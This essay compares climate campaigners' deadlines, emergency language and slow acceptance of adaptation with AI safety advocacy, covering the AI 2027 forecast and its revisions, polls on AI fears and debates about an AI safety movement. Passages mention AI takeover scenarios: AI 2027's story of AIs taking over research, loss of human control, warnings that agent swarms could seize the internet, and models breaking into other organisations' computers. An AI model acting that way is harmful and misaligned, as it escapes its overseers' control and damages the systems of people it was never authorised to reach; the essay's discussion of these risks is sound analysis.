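*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) is the most systematic count of failed dates. It covers 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had expired, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the study, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). The average time to the predicted catastrophe barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 later ones.

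About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Predictions that didn't mention uncertainty tended to produce more search results, so Rode and Fischbeck infer that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science.

The failure rate is weaker evidence against these forecasts than it seems. As Rode says, people can only observe an apocalyptic forecast failing, because nobody would be left to record a success. Many of the warnings are also conditional. Prince Charles, who made more than one of the forecasts in the study, warned of irretrievable collapse if people failed to act. If the date passes without a visible collapse, the threat may have been imaginary, or collapse may have become unavoidable without anyone noticing. The finding about visibility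 has a simpler weakness, because a prince gets more coverage than a climate modeller whether or not he mentions uncertainty.

Rode and Fischbeck recommend earning trust with small, frequent, short-term predictions before asking people to believe a large one. The advice is sensible, but they counted forecasts and search results and didn't measure whether trust in scientists fell. Experiments on repeated false alarms test this effect on trust more directly.

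### What deadlines achieved

People act on deadlines in ordinary life, so campaigners had good reason to think a date would work better than a temperature. Asayama borrows a term from research on scarcity, the "focus dividend", for the extra attention people give to whatever is running out. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the 12-year deadline may have added to the sense of urgency, and links it to the school strikes, the protest group Extinction Rebellion and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. Asayama also credits the deadline with some of the energy behind the Green New Deal, an American plan that covered jobs, housing and health care as well as emissions.

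The dates support only part of this. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, seven weeks before the IPCC report came out, so the deadline can't have started the youth movement, though it may well have helped it spread. Britain's net-zero law of June 2019 has a clearer link to the report. A week after the report came out, ministers asked their official advisers to reconsider the national target, and the advisers recommended net zero by 2050, in line with the IPCC's route to 1.5°C. That date is a target rather than a deadline, because a country that reaches net zero in 2053 will still have done most of the good.

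Few people have measured how deadlines affect public opinion. Yale's regular survey of Americans found that the share it classes as "alarmed" about global warming rose by eight points, to 29%, between March and December 2018. The IPCC report came out in that period, but so did a grim US government climate assessment, and California had its deadliest wildfire. The survey can't separate their effects. The deadline probably drew attention for a year or two. Any effect on emissions isn't visible in the global figures, which kept rising until the pandemic.

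### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known date in AI safety is in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story that a small group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become superintelligent. It has two endings, one of them hopeful. The group wrote that the story was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. By the definitions above it is a forecast, because it sets no date after which action is useless.

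The forecast was also easy to misread, because it named the single most likely year for AGI, not the year by which the chance of AGI reached 50%. If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later, the most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A footnote on the front page of *AI 2027* explained the difference. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, later wrote in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that his own 50% date had moved to 2028 before publication, too late to rewrite the story. The story's details were also guesses, and in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs develop a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

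The group has published its forecast revisions. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). "Expert-level AI" means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. "Full coding automation" means that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

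| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Expert-level AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Expert-level AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Expert-level AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| January 2026 | Full coding automation | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full coding automation | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full coding automation | November 2027 | January 2030 |

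The ranges around these dates are wide. In August, Lifland gave full coding automation a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

The forecast dates moved again in November. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of that much speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of expert-level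 AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

That conclusion may be premature. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirms METR's findings but argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. Going from there to beating experts in every field may require data from outside AI research that is slow to collect. METR's report does not cover that problem, so anyone who doubted that step in October had no reason to stop doubting it in November.

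### How critics used the revisions

When the dates moved later, much of the press treated the change as a retreat. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called a forecast a "deadline". The Irish Examiner reprinted a Guardian story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which made it sound almost as if Kokotajlo controlled the timeline. The magazine Inc. went further in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

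The AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that several of the articles had compared its old most likely year with a new middle estimate. That comparison gives a shift of about seven years, from April 2027 to 2034, whereas Kokotajlo's even-odds date for expert-level AI had moved by about two and a half years. The group admitted that it had not displayed its old middle estimates very prominently.

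The story's fame made the revisions more damaging. Vice President JD Vance had mentioned it in public, which is rare for a policy paper, and the year in the title surely helped. When the dates slipped, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, had called the story fiction from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he took Krishnan to feel cheated and argued that people had been building their world around a fantasy. The episode fits Rode and Fischbeck's finding about visibility quite well, since the story put the year in its title and its doubts in a footnote.

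Critics also use failed predictions on one subject against warnings on another. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses a mistaken job forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton against warnings about AI more generally. Company forecasts could cause the same problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. If it is, any campaigner who has quoted the company's date will be embarrassed too.

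### Who was actually too early

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most forecasters expected too little AI progress, contrary to the impression given by the fuss over *AI 2027*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and by a modest margin. What they promised in six months generally took six to 18.

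Benjamin Todd's own forecasts were also wrong. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem.

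The forecasts in *AI 2027* were comparatively accurate. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

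Todd's scoring is limited mostly to test scores and revenue, and forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. An earlier review, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, discusses forecasters who had predicted too much progress, and notes that people can agree about future test scores while disagreeing about how informative those scores are. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045 may think that passing exams is a poor guide to doing a job. Still, most people who were wrong expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so the record gives little support to the charge that AI safety advocates keep raising false alarms about its speed.

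The revisions also differ from those of the climate deadlines, which can only move later once they expire. In 2018, Kokotajlo put even odds on AGI by about 2070. By the end of 2022 he had moved that date up to 2027, and by January 2026 he had pushed it back to the end of 2030. He has since moved it earlier again. Changes in both directions suggest that a forecaster is responding to evidence, but swings this large also show that no one should rely much on the latest date.

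### Early arrivals and expired deadlines

If AI reaches a dangerous ability before the forecast date, people are caught unprepared. In January 2026, Lifland gave even odds that expert-level AI would arrive by January 2035. A government that needed five years to prepare and planned around that date would have begun in 2030. By November, the group thought such AI might well arrive before 2028, in which case a five-year programme should have begun before 2023.

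An expired deadline doesn't reduce the time left to prepare, but it weakens the case for acting at all. Campaigners who said 2027 was the last chance will have to explain in 2028 why there is still a chance, and their supporters may have given up by then. A forecaster whose predicted date slips can publish a new one and keep the same advice. The public may trust the forecaster less, as the reaction to *AI 2027* shows, but the reasons for preparing are unchanged.

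In AI, campaign deadlines are hard to separate from real points of no return, because loss of human control could be one. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put the chance of passing "the point of no return" by 2030 at about 50%. Giving a probability makes this deadline more honest than a ticking clock, since half of all such claims should expire without incident. The November 2026 update comes closer to campaigning. In it, Lifland and colleagues argue that if AI able to replace the best researchers is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow down first, because they are not on course to make such a system safe. That deadline follows from the forecast, so the argument is sound if the forecast is right, but Lifland and colleagues have changed the forecast in every update this year.

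Headlines have already begun to omit the forecasters' uncertainty. The update's subtitle says it looks as if the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", but the text gives roughly even odds of expert-level AI by then. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the American defence news site Defense One, that superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. Campaigners who repeat the year without the odds will turn a forecast into a deadline that, on the forecasters' own figures, is about as likely as not to pass without expert-level AI.

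The year 2027 could also pass uneventfully because the campaign worked. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do, 2028 may begin without a superhuman researcher, and critics will count 2027 among the failed predictions. Campaigners can limit the damage by stating that assumption now, every time they mention the year.

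## Emergency language and who responds to it

Campaigners can convey urgency without naming a date. Urgency framing means the words and comparisons they use to tell people how soon action is needed. Climate advocates have changed their framing several times since 1988, and researchers have tested whether the strongest words work better than mild ones.

### From "climate change" to "cheap energy"

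For about thirty years most climate advocates used scientific terms such as risks, probabilities and degrees of warming, and called the problem "global warming" or "climate change". In 2002 the political strategist Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to use "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming".

The language used about climate change became more urgent from about 2018. In May 2019 The Guardian told its journalists to prefer "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". *From “Climate Change” to “Climate Crisis”?* quotes the editor, Katharine Viner, who thought "climate change" sounded too "passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing. Oxford Dictionaries made "climate emergency" its word of the year for 2019, after use of the phrase rose more than a hundredfold in twelve months. By the end of 2020 the UN secretary-general was asking every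 country to declare a climate emergency.

Since about 2022 many advocates have talked first about benefits that people would notice sooner. After Russia invaded Ukraine, European governments promoted wind and solar power as a way to stop buying Russian gas. American Democrats named their big clean-energy law the Inflation Reduction Act. Doctors had started by 2015, when a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet said that tackling climate change could be the century's greatest opportunity to improve health. Since the 2024 election Democrats have talked less about the climate and more about "cheap energy", according to the environmental news site Grist.

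In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate talks in Belém, Bill Gates, a long-standing funder of clean energy, wrote in a memo that climate change would do serious harm, above all in the poorest countries, but would not end civilisation. He argued that a "doomsday outlook" kept advocates focused on near-term emissions goals when money for health and farming would do more good.

Experts who spoke to Grist welcomed Gates's interest in helping people cope with warming, but said his memo set up a needless choice between that and cutting emissions. The social scientist Susanne Moser said that in a world 3°C warmer people would be "living in ruins". President Trump treated the memo as a confession and declared victory over the climate "hoax". Gates had titled an earlier book *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*, which made it easy to present his change of tone as a reversal of his views.

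### Why alarm fades

The economist Anthony Downs explained in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) why public alarm rarely lasts, using what he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages:

1. A serious problem exists, and experts know about it, but most people don't.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever is causing the problem.
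4. Interest falls. Some people lose heart, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. A newer issue usually takes over the news.
5. The problem goes into a long twilight, with occasional revivals. The laws and agencies that governments created during the alarm mostly survive.

Public interest in climate change has gone through this cycle more than once. It rose after 1988, rose again with Al Gore's film in 2006, and fell after the financial crisis and the failure of the Copenhagen summit. Alarm grew again in 2018, and in France the third stage followed almost immediately, when drivers in yellow vests began months of protest against a fuel tax that the government had defended on climate grounds. Stronger language can help start the second stage, but it doesn't reduce the costs that people discover in the third. It may also make the subject more threatening,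 which Downs gave as one reason people stop paying attention.

Downs thought an issue was likely to follow the cycle if most people weren't suffering much from it, if its causes benefited many people or a powerful few, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold attention. AI in 2026 meets the first two conditions. It may not meet the third, because journalists keep having new models and incidents to report. Alarm about AI may therefore last longer than alarm about the climate did, though this is a guess based on a theory Downs never meant as a precise forecast.

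### What stronger words do to readers

The most direct test of the terms "climate emergency" and "climate crisis" found almost no effect. Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, compared them with "climate change" in mock Twitter news posts. According to Grist, more than 2,300 people took part. Some posts described threats such as wildfires, some described responses, and some did both.

Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reported that the term "emergency" made no difference to readers' fear or hope, their support for climate policies, or their intention to take political action. It made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy. If the researchers divided the readers evenly, about 770 saw each term, which would give the experiment a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of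 how widely answers vary). Any effect the experiment missed is therefore probably small.

A larger American experiment in 2024 found that people were less concerned about climate change when it was called a crisis or an emergency. In *Should we change the term we use for “climate change”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra questioned 5,137 people about the problem under different names. About 70% said they were concerned about "climate change" or "global warming", Grist reported, against 65% for "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" and 48% for "climate justice". People who didn't recognise a term were less likely to express concern or support climate policy, so the researchers recommend using familiar words. But unfamiliarity may not be the cause, since people who have never heard of a "climate emergency" probably follow the subject less closely anyway.

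Results also vary by country and politics. In a 2020 study in Taiwan, the term "climate crisis" backfired among people with conservative views. Feldman and Hart looked for the same reaction among Americans and didn't find it.

Changing a single word is a weak treatment, and messages written to frighten people do have some effect. "Appealing to Fear" (2015), a review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, pooled 248 samples with about 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also included steps people could take.

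In a study of climate news, Feldman and Hart (2018) found that fear and hope both increased support for climate policy, while anger pushed liberals and conservatives further apart. Articles about remedies raised hope but reduced fear, which could offset part of the support gained through hope.

Defenders of emergency language often conflate the claim that it gets attention with the claim that it wins support for policy. The evidence on attention is mixed. *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* (2026) summarises a study in which people read real headlines rewritten to stress either crisis or opportunity. The opportunity versions made people keener to read and share the story and helped them remember it better. But reactions to a single headline can't show what happens when a movement repeats a word for months. In *The climate emergency*, Hayes (2021) criticises the language but credits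 it with helping protest groups grow and forcing policymakers to listen.

There is much less evidence that the words increase support for policy. In the experiments on "crisis" and "emergency", neither word did. Hayes also worries, like those who oppose deadlines, that governments in a hurry will choose drastic remedies. Hayes therefore regards "emergency" as useful for mobilising people but a poor guide for officials. That seems about right, although officials often act only because people have mobilised.

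### What Americans fear about AI

People in AI safety mostly stress extinction and loss of control. Many Americans share those fears when a pollster raises them, but more of them expect job losses, and few treat AI as a political priority. The table draws on 2026 polls by Pew Research Center (2026), YouGov and Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and on The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

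| Belief or worry | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Technology's effect on misinformation is a concern | 84% | YouGov |
| Future AI could threaten human survival, and this is a concern | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| AI will mean fewer American jobs within 20 years | 71% | Pew Research Center, June |
| A technology will end the human race, and this is a concern | 41% | YouGov |
| AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | The Argument, May–June |
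| AI is one of my two most important issues | 6% | The Argument, May–June |

The three figures on extinction are far apart, partly because people can be concerned that something could happen without thinking it likely. Only the Quinnipiac poll was taken after the summer's break-ins and September's warnings. Even then, 52% of its respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, hardly changed since March, so six months of alarming news had apparently not made people more pessimistic about their own dealings with AI.

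The Argument's poll most clearly distinguishes voters who are alarmed about AI from those who make it a priority. Of the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of voters) left AI out of their top two issues, so 2% of voters expected extinction and made AI a priority. Since 6% made AI a priority altogether, about two-thirds of that group didn't think extinction likely. Rounding makes the fraction rough, but most of them evidently had other reasons for prioritizing AI.

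Support for regulation is already high. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and just as many wanted it to protect workers. Advocates who turn to more frightening language would be trying to win an argument they have already largely won, when the harder job is getting people to vote on the issue.

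AI divides Americans by party, though so far less sharply than climate change does. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI development was too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a slightly wider gap on danger, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

### Whether to build a mass movement

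Some activists want to turn this concern into a mass movement like the climate movement. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel recommended copying what had worked for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes people who have since tried to build one by protesting and going on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices.

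They argue that quiet persuasion has won little that lasted. AI safety researchers helped shape President Biden's 2023 order on AI, for example, but President Trump revoked it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, adds that a movement benefits from having many kinds of group. Britons disliked the protesters who blocked motorways for Insulate Britain, but Social Change Lab credits them with raising interest in home insulation, which helped more moderate groups. Rogers also sees the lack of a common aim among AI campaigners as an obstacle. Climate groups disagree about almost everything else, but they all want to slow warming, whereas striking screenwriters, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence share no such aim.

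In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), AI policy writer Anton Leicht made the fullest case against the idea. Leicht starts from the fact that experts keep changing their minds about which policies would help. A movement formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be stuck with a useless demand, because supporters tend to see a change of goal as betrayal. It also could not measure its success. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, to take over the movement.

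Leicht also thinks the attempt could damage what AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If donors in AI safety had organised that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. Careful researchers would also get the blame for whatever the most extreme protesters did.

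That last fear has since become more concrete. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the public chat of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and points out that decades of climate activism led to little violence against oil executives.

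A third group would begin with jobs, children and data centres, and introduce extinction later or leave it in the background. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among AI worries in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls the everyday harms symptoms of a single disease, the enormous and unchecked power that a few billionaires are gaining. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI whatever happens, and thinks whoever has organised by then will shape the legislation.

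The Argument's figures support McCoy on recruitment, since most voters who already rank AI as their top issue don't expect it to cause extinction. Leicht is more persuasive about what happens after people join. Those who gather to stop a data centre may win and go home without having affected the most capable models.

The two positions are closer than they look. Leicht himself recommends narrow groups built around particular concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. He objects mainly to joining such groups together under the label of AI safety. They could still support the same demand if it served all their purposes. Independent safety testing is a good candidate because it has 86% support and could appeal equally to parents worried about chatbots and researchers worried about superintelligence.

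### Warnings from people who sell the product

In September 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with them, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. He thought that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

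Critics replied that this was advertising. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who warn of extinction are telling investors how important their work is. Serazio, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), allows that the danger may be real and the warnings sincere, but thinks they help to sell the product anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a technology that could wipe out civilisation could presumably also do routine office work.

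The marketing explanation fits some warnings better than others. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is immensely powerful, while a researcher who resigns has less to gain. Amodei's request falls somewhere between, because a slowdown would delay Anthropic's own products but might also make it harder for weaker rivals to catch up. The danger can be real even if a warning has a commercial motive, and by September several companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers.

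Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, gives data centres and military AI as examples. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Politicians and newspapers have limited time, however, so talk of extinction could still keep them from other subjects.

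The damage to trust may matter more. Oil companies spent years playing down global warming, and the people who raised the alarm were mostly scientists with nothing to sell. AI companies, by contrast, helped raise the alarm about AI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI-testing group METR, has said that if people very worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive's warning gets enormous coverage, but most of the audience already distrusts the speaker.

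### Earlier than climate advocates, by the calendar

Climate advocates spent about thirty years talking about scientific risk before they adopted emergency language, and most of them began to lead with household bills only a few years later. AI safety advocates began their public campaign with emergency language, in the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023. By the spring of 2026, about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, people such as McCoy were urging them to lead with jobs and children, far sooner than climate advocates made a similar change.

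But only part of the field has changed. The warnings that reached the most people in 2026 were still about human extinction, and they came from the AI companies and their former employees. How early the change is also depends on when the most capable AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, organisers who start in 2026 to recruit people worried about their jobs will have more than a decade. If it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, they will have about a year, which is less time than the climate movement took to agree on what to call the problem.

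## Why climate advocates were slow to accept adaptation

For most of the 1990s and early 2000s, many campaigners for emissions cuts avoided discussing adaptation, and some attacked those who raised it. They feared that people who thought they could cope with a warmer climate would stop trying to prevent one. Researchers have since looked for this effect and found little evidence of it.

### From ordinary option to taboo

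In the 1980s, people who worked on climate policy regarded adaptation as an ordinary and important option, and the science gave them good reason to. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC noted that the climate responds to emissions after a delay, so the world "may already be committed to a certain degree of change". Three years later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that if climate change was inevitable, so was adapting to it. It advised people to prepare, especially for changes affecting things that last a long time or adjust slowly, such as large structures and forests.

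The geographer Ian Burton was almost alone when he took up adaptation research in the 1990s. In Ostrander's *The Fervent Debate Over the Best Way to Confront Global Warming*, he recalls, only half joking, that colleagues who worked on emissions called him "the enemy" and said he was undermining their case.

Al Gore expressed this attitude most famously in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, where he called faith in adaptation a "kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in the ability to react in time". He was attacking the idea that people can adapt to just about anything, and some serious people did hold similar views. In 1991, Jesse Ausubel, a researcher at Rockefeller University, had written in *Nature* that societies were becoming less vulnerable to the climate as work moved indoors. Gore had good reason to doubt that this would be enough, but he seemed to condemn the whole field, including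 researchers such as Burton who also wanted emissions cuts.

Fossil fuel companies and their allies were then disputing that the planet was warming at all, so many of them also refused to discuss how to adapt to it.

The UN climate convention of 1992 mentioned adaptation but focused mostly on emissions. Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining “climate change”*, traces this to the convention's definition of "climate change" as change that people cause by altering the atmosphere, beyond natural variation. The IPCC's definition includes any change in the climate, whatever the cause. Under the narrower definition, the obvious remedy is to stop altering the atmosphere, and preparing for floods seems to fall outside climate policy.

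Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, used a thought experiment to show students how odd this reluctance was. He asked them to imagine a world with the same warming and damage, but caused by a slightly brighter sun. Someone would usually recommend adaptation for that world and emissions cuts for the real one. Pielke would then ask why adaptation made sense in only one of them, when people on the coast would want a storm-proof house in both.

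### What poor and island states wanted

Leaders of poor countries and small islands had no such taboo. They were already asking for money and technical help with adaptation during the negotiations over the convention, because rising seas threatened to flood much of Bangladesh and most of the Maldives. The social scientist Lisa Schipper, who attended many of the early talks, told Ostrander that rich countries tried to avoid the subject. They worried that paying for adaptation would look like admitting responsibility for the damage. The poor countries won a sentence in the convention that commits rich ones to help the most vulnerable with the costs of adaptation, but it specifies no amount.

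The convention's definition then made the money hard to get. The Global Environment Facility, which funded projects under the convention, could cover only the share of harm from human-caused climate change. If a flood barrier cost $10 million and human-caused climate change accounted for a fifth of the damage it would prevent, the fund could pay $2 million. The country would first have to show that the share was a fifth, then find the other $8 million elsewhere. Observers at the 2004 climate talks reported that the poorest countries found the fund set up for them "almost inaccessible" in practice.

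Adaptation became more prominent in the negotiations partly because mitigation was failing. In 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would not implement the Kyoto Protocol, and the agreement governments reached at Marrakesh later that year included far more on adaptation than earlier ones. In 2002 developing countries put forward the Delhi Declaration, which called for more attention to adaptation in the talks.

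So adaptation was neglected both because climate advocates were slow to accept it and because rich governments didn't want to pay for it.

### The 2007 argument in *Nature*

In February 2007, Pielke, Prins and two other policy researchers attacked the taboo on adaptation in *Climate change 2007*. They compared the climate movement's distaste for adaptation with the American religious right's distaste for sex education, since both groups thought that preparing people for a danger would encourage them to take more risks. They gave three reasons why the taboo could not last.

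The first was a mismatch of timescales. Even successful emissions cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate, and past emissions had already made some change unavoidable. Pielke's earlier paper cites a calculation by the climate scientist Tom Wigley that the effect of the Kyoto Protocol, if fully carried out, would be undetectable for many decades. People who would face floods and droughts in the meantime needed other help.

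Second, societies were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as rapid population growth on coasts and in dry regions. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, much of the argument was about whether global warming had made the storm worse, although scientists had known for decades that such a disaster was coming with or without warming. In the 2005 paper, Pielke cited a calculation he and his colleagues had made using the IPCC's own assumptions, which found that losses from tropical storms in 2050 would be 22 to 60 times more sensitive to growth in population and wealth than to changes in the storms. He also quoted an estimate that 8.8 billion people would live at risk of malaria by the 2080s even without climate change, and that climate change would add at most 323 million. Halting all further warming would reduce the total by at most about 3.5%.

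These comparisons work best for dangers that were already large. They would look very different for a coral island a metre or two above the sea, where most of the danger comes from rising water.

The third reason was that the people who stood to suffer most were asking for adaptation. Pielke and colleagues objected to treating adaptation as necessary only if mitigation failed, which left poor people exposed while governments waited to see whether it would. According to Arizona State University's *Adaptation to global climate change is an essential response to a warming planet* (2007), they wanted governments to invest at least as much in adaptation as they had in the UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol.

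The timescale argument is the strongest of the three because it holds however well emissions cuts go. It is also the oldest, since the IPCC supplied its main premise in 1990.

Two of the four, Pielke and Daniel Sarewitz, had made a similar case in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 2000. Gore himself came to support adaptation in September 2008. The University of Colorado's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him telling *The Economist*, "I've changed my mind". He said poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. *The Economist* wrote that environmentalists used to regard adaptation as something like putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was desirable but less important than changing course.

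By then the field was growing from almost nothing. Lara Hansen, who began working on adaptation for the World Wildlife Fund in the early 2000s, used to joke with colleagues that all the world's experts on it could fit in an elevator. She thinks the biggest push in the United States came when the Obama administration required federal agencies to write adaptation plans, which led many states and cities to write their own.

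### Promises and money since Cancún

At Cancún in 2010 governments agreed that adaptation should have the same priority as mitigation, and they set up a process to help the poorest countries write national plans. They also confirmed that rich countries would raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for both. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a global goal on adaptation, but with no figure and no way to measure progress. Rich countries were still worried about liability, so they insisted on a statement that the agreement's article on loss and damage gave no basis for claiming compensation.

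Money for adaptation came slowly. At Glasgow in 2021, rich countries promised to double their 2019 adaptation finance to about $40 billion a year by 2025. At Belém in 2025, governments called for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 and adopted 59 voluntary indicators for the Paris Agreement's adaptation goal. The table compares these targets with the UN Environment Programme's estimate of what developing countries need, as Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) reported it in November.

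| Adaptation finance for developing countries | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Public money from abroad in 2024 | 28.2–31.7 |
| Glasgow goal for 2025 | 40 |
| Belém goal for 2035 | 85–120 |
| Estimated need by 2035 | 305 |

The money supplied for adaptation in 2024 was about a tenth of the estimated need. If governments meet the Belém goal, they will cover 20% to 29% of that need after inflation. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out what private companies will have to spend on their own protection, which could double it.

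Such estimates are rough. A year earlier, Watkiss, Butera and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation finance gap*, put the need at $310 billion a year using models and $365 billion using countries' own plans. Governments hoping for money have some reason to estimate high, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The gap is also not closing. Watkiss and colleagues found that the funding fell from $28 billion in 2022 to $26 billion in 2023, and the newer report, whose figures are not quite comparable, shows a rise of only about $1 billion in 2024. More encouragingly, developing countries increased their funding for one another from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024.

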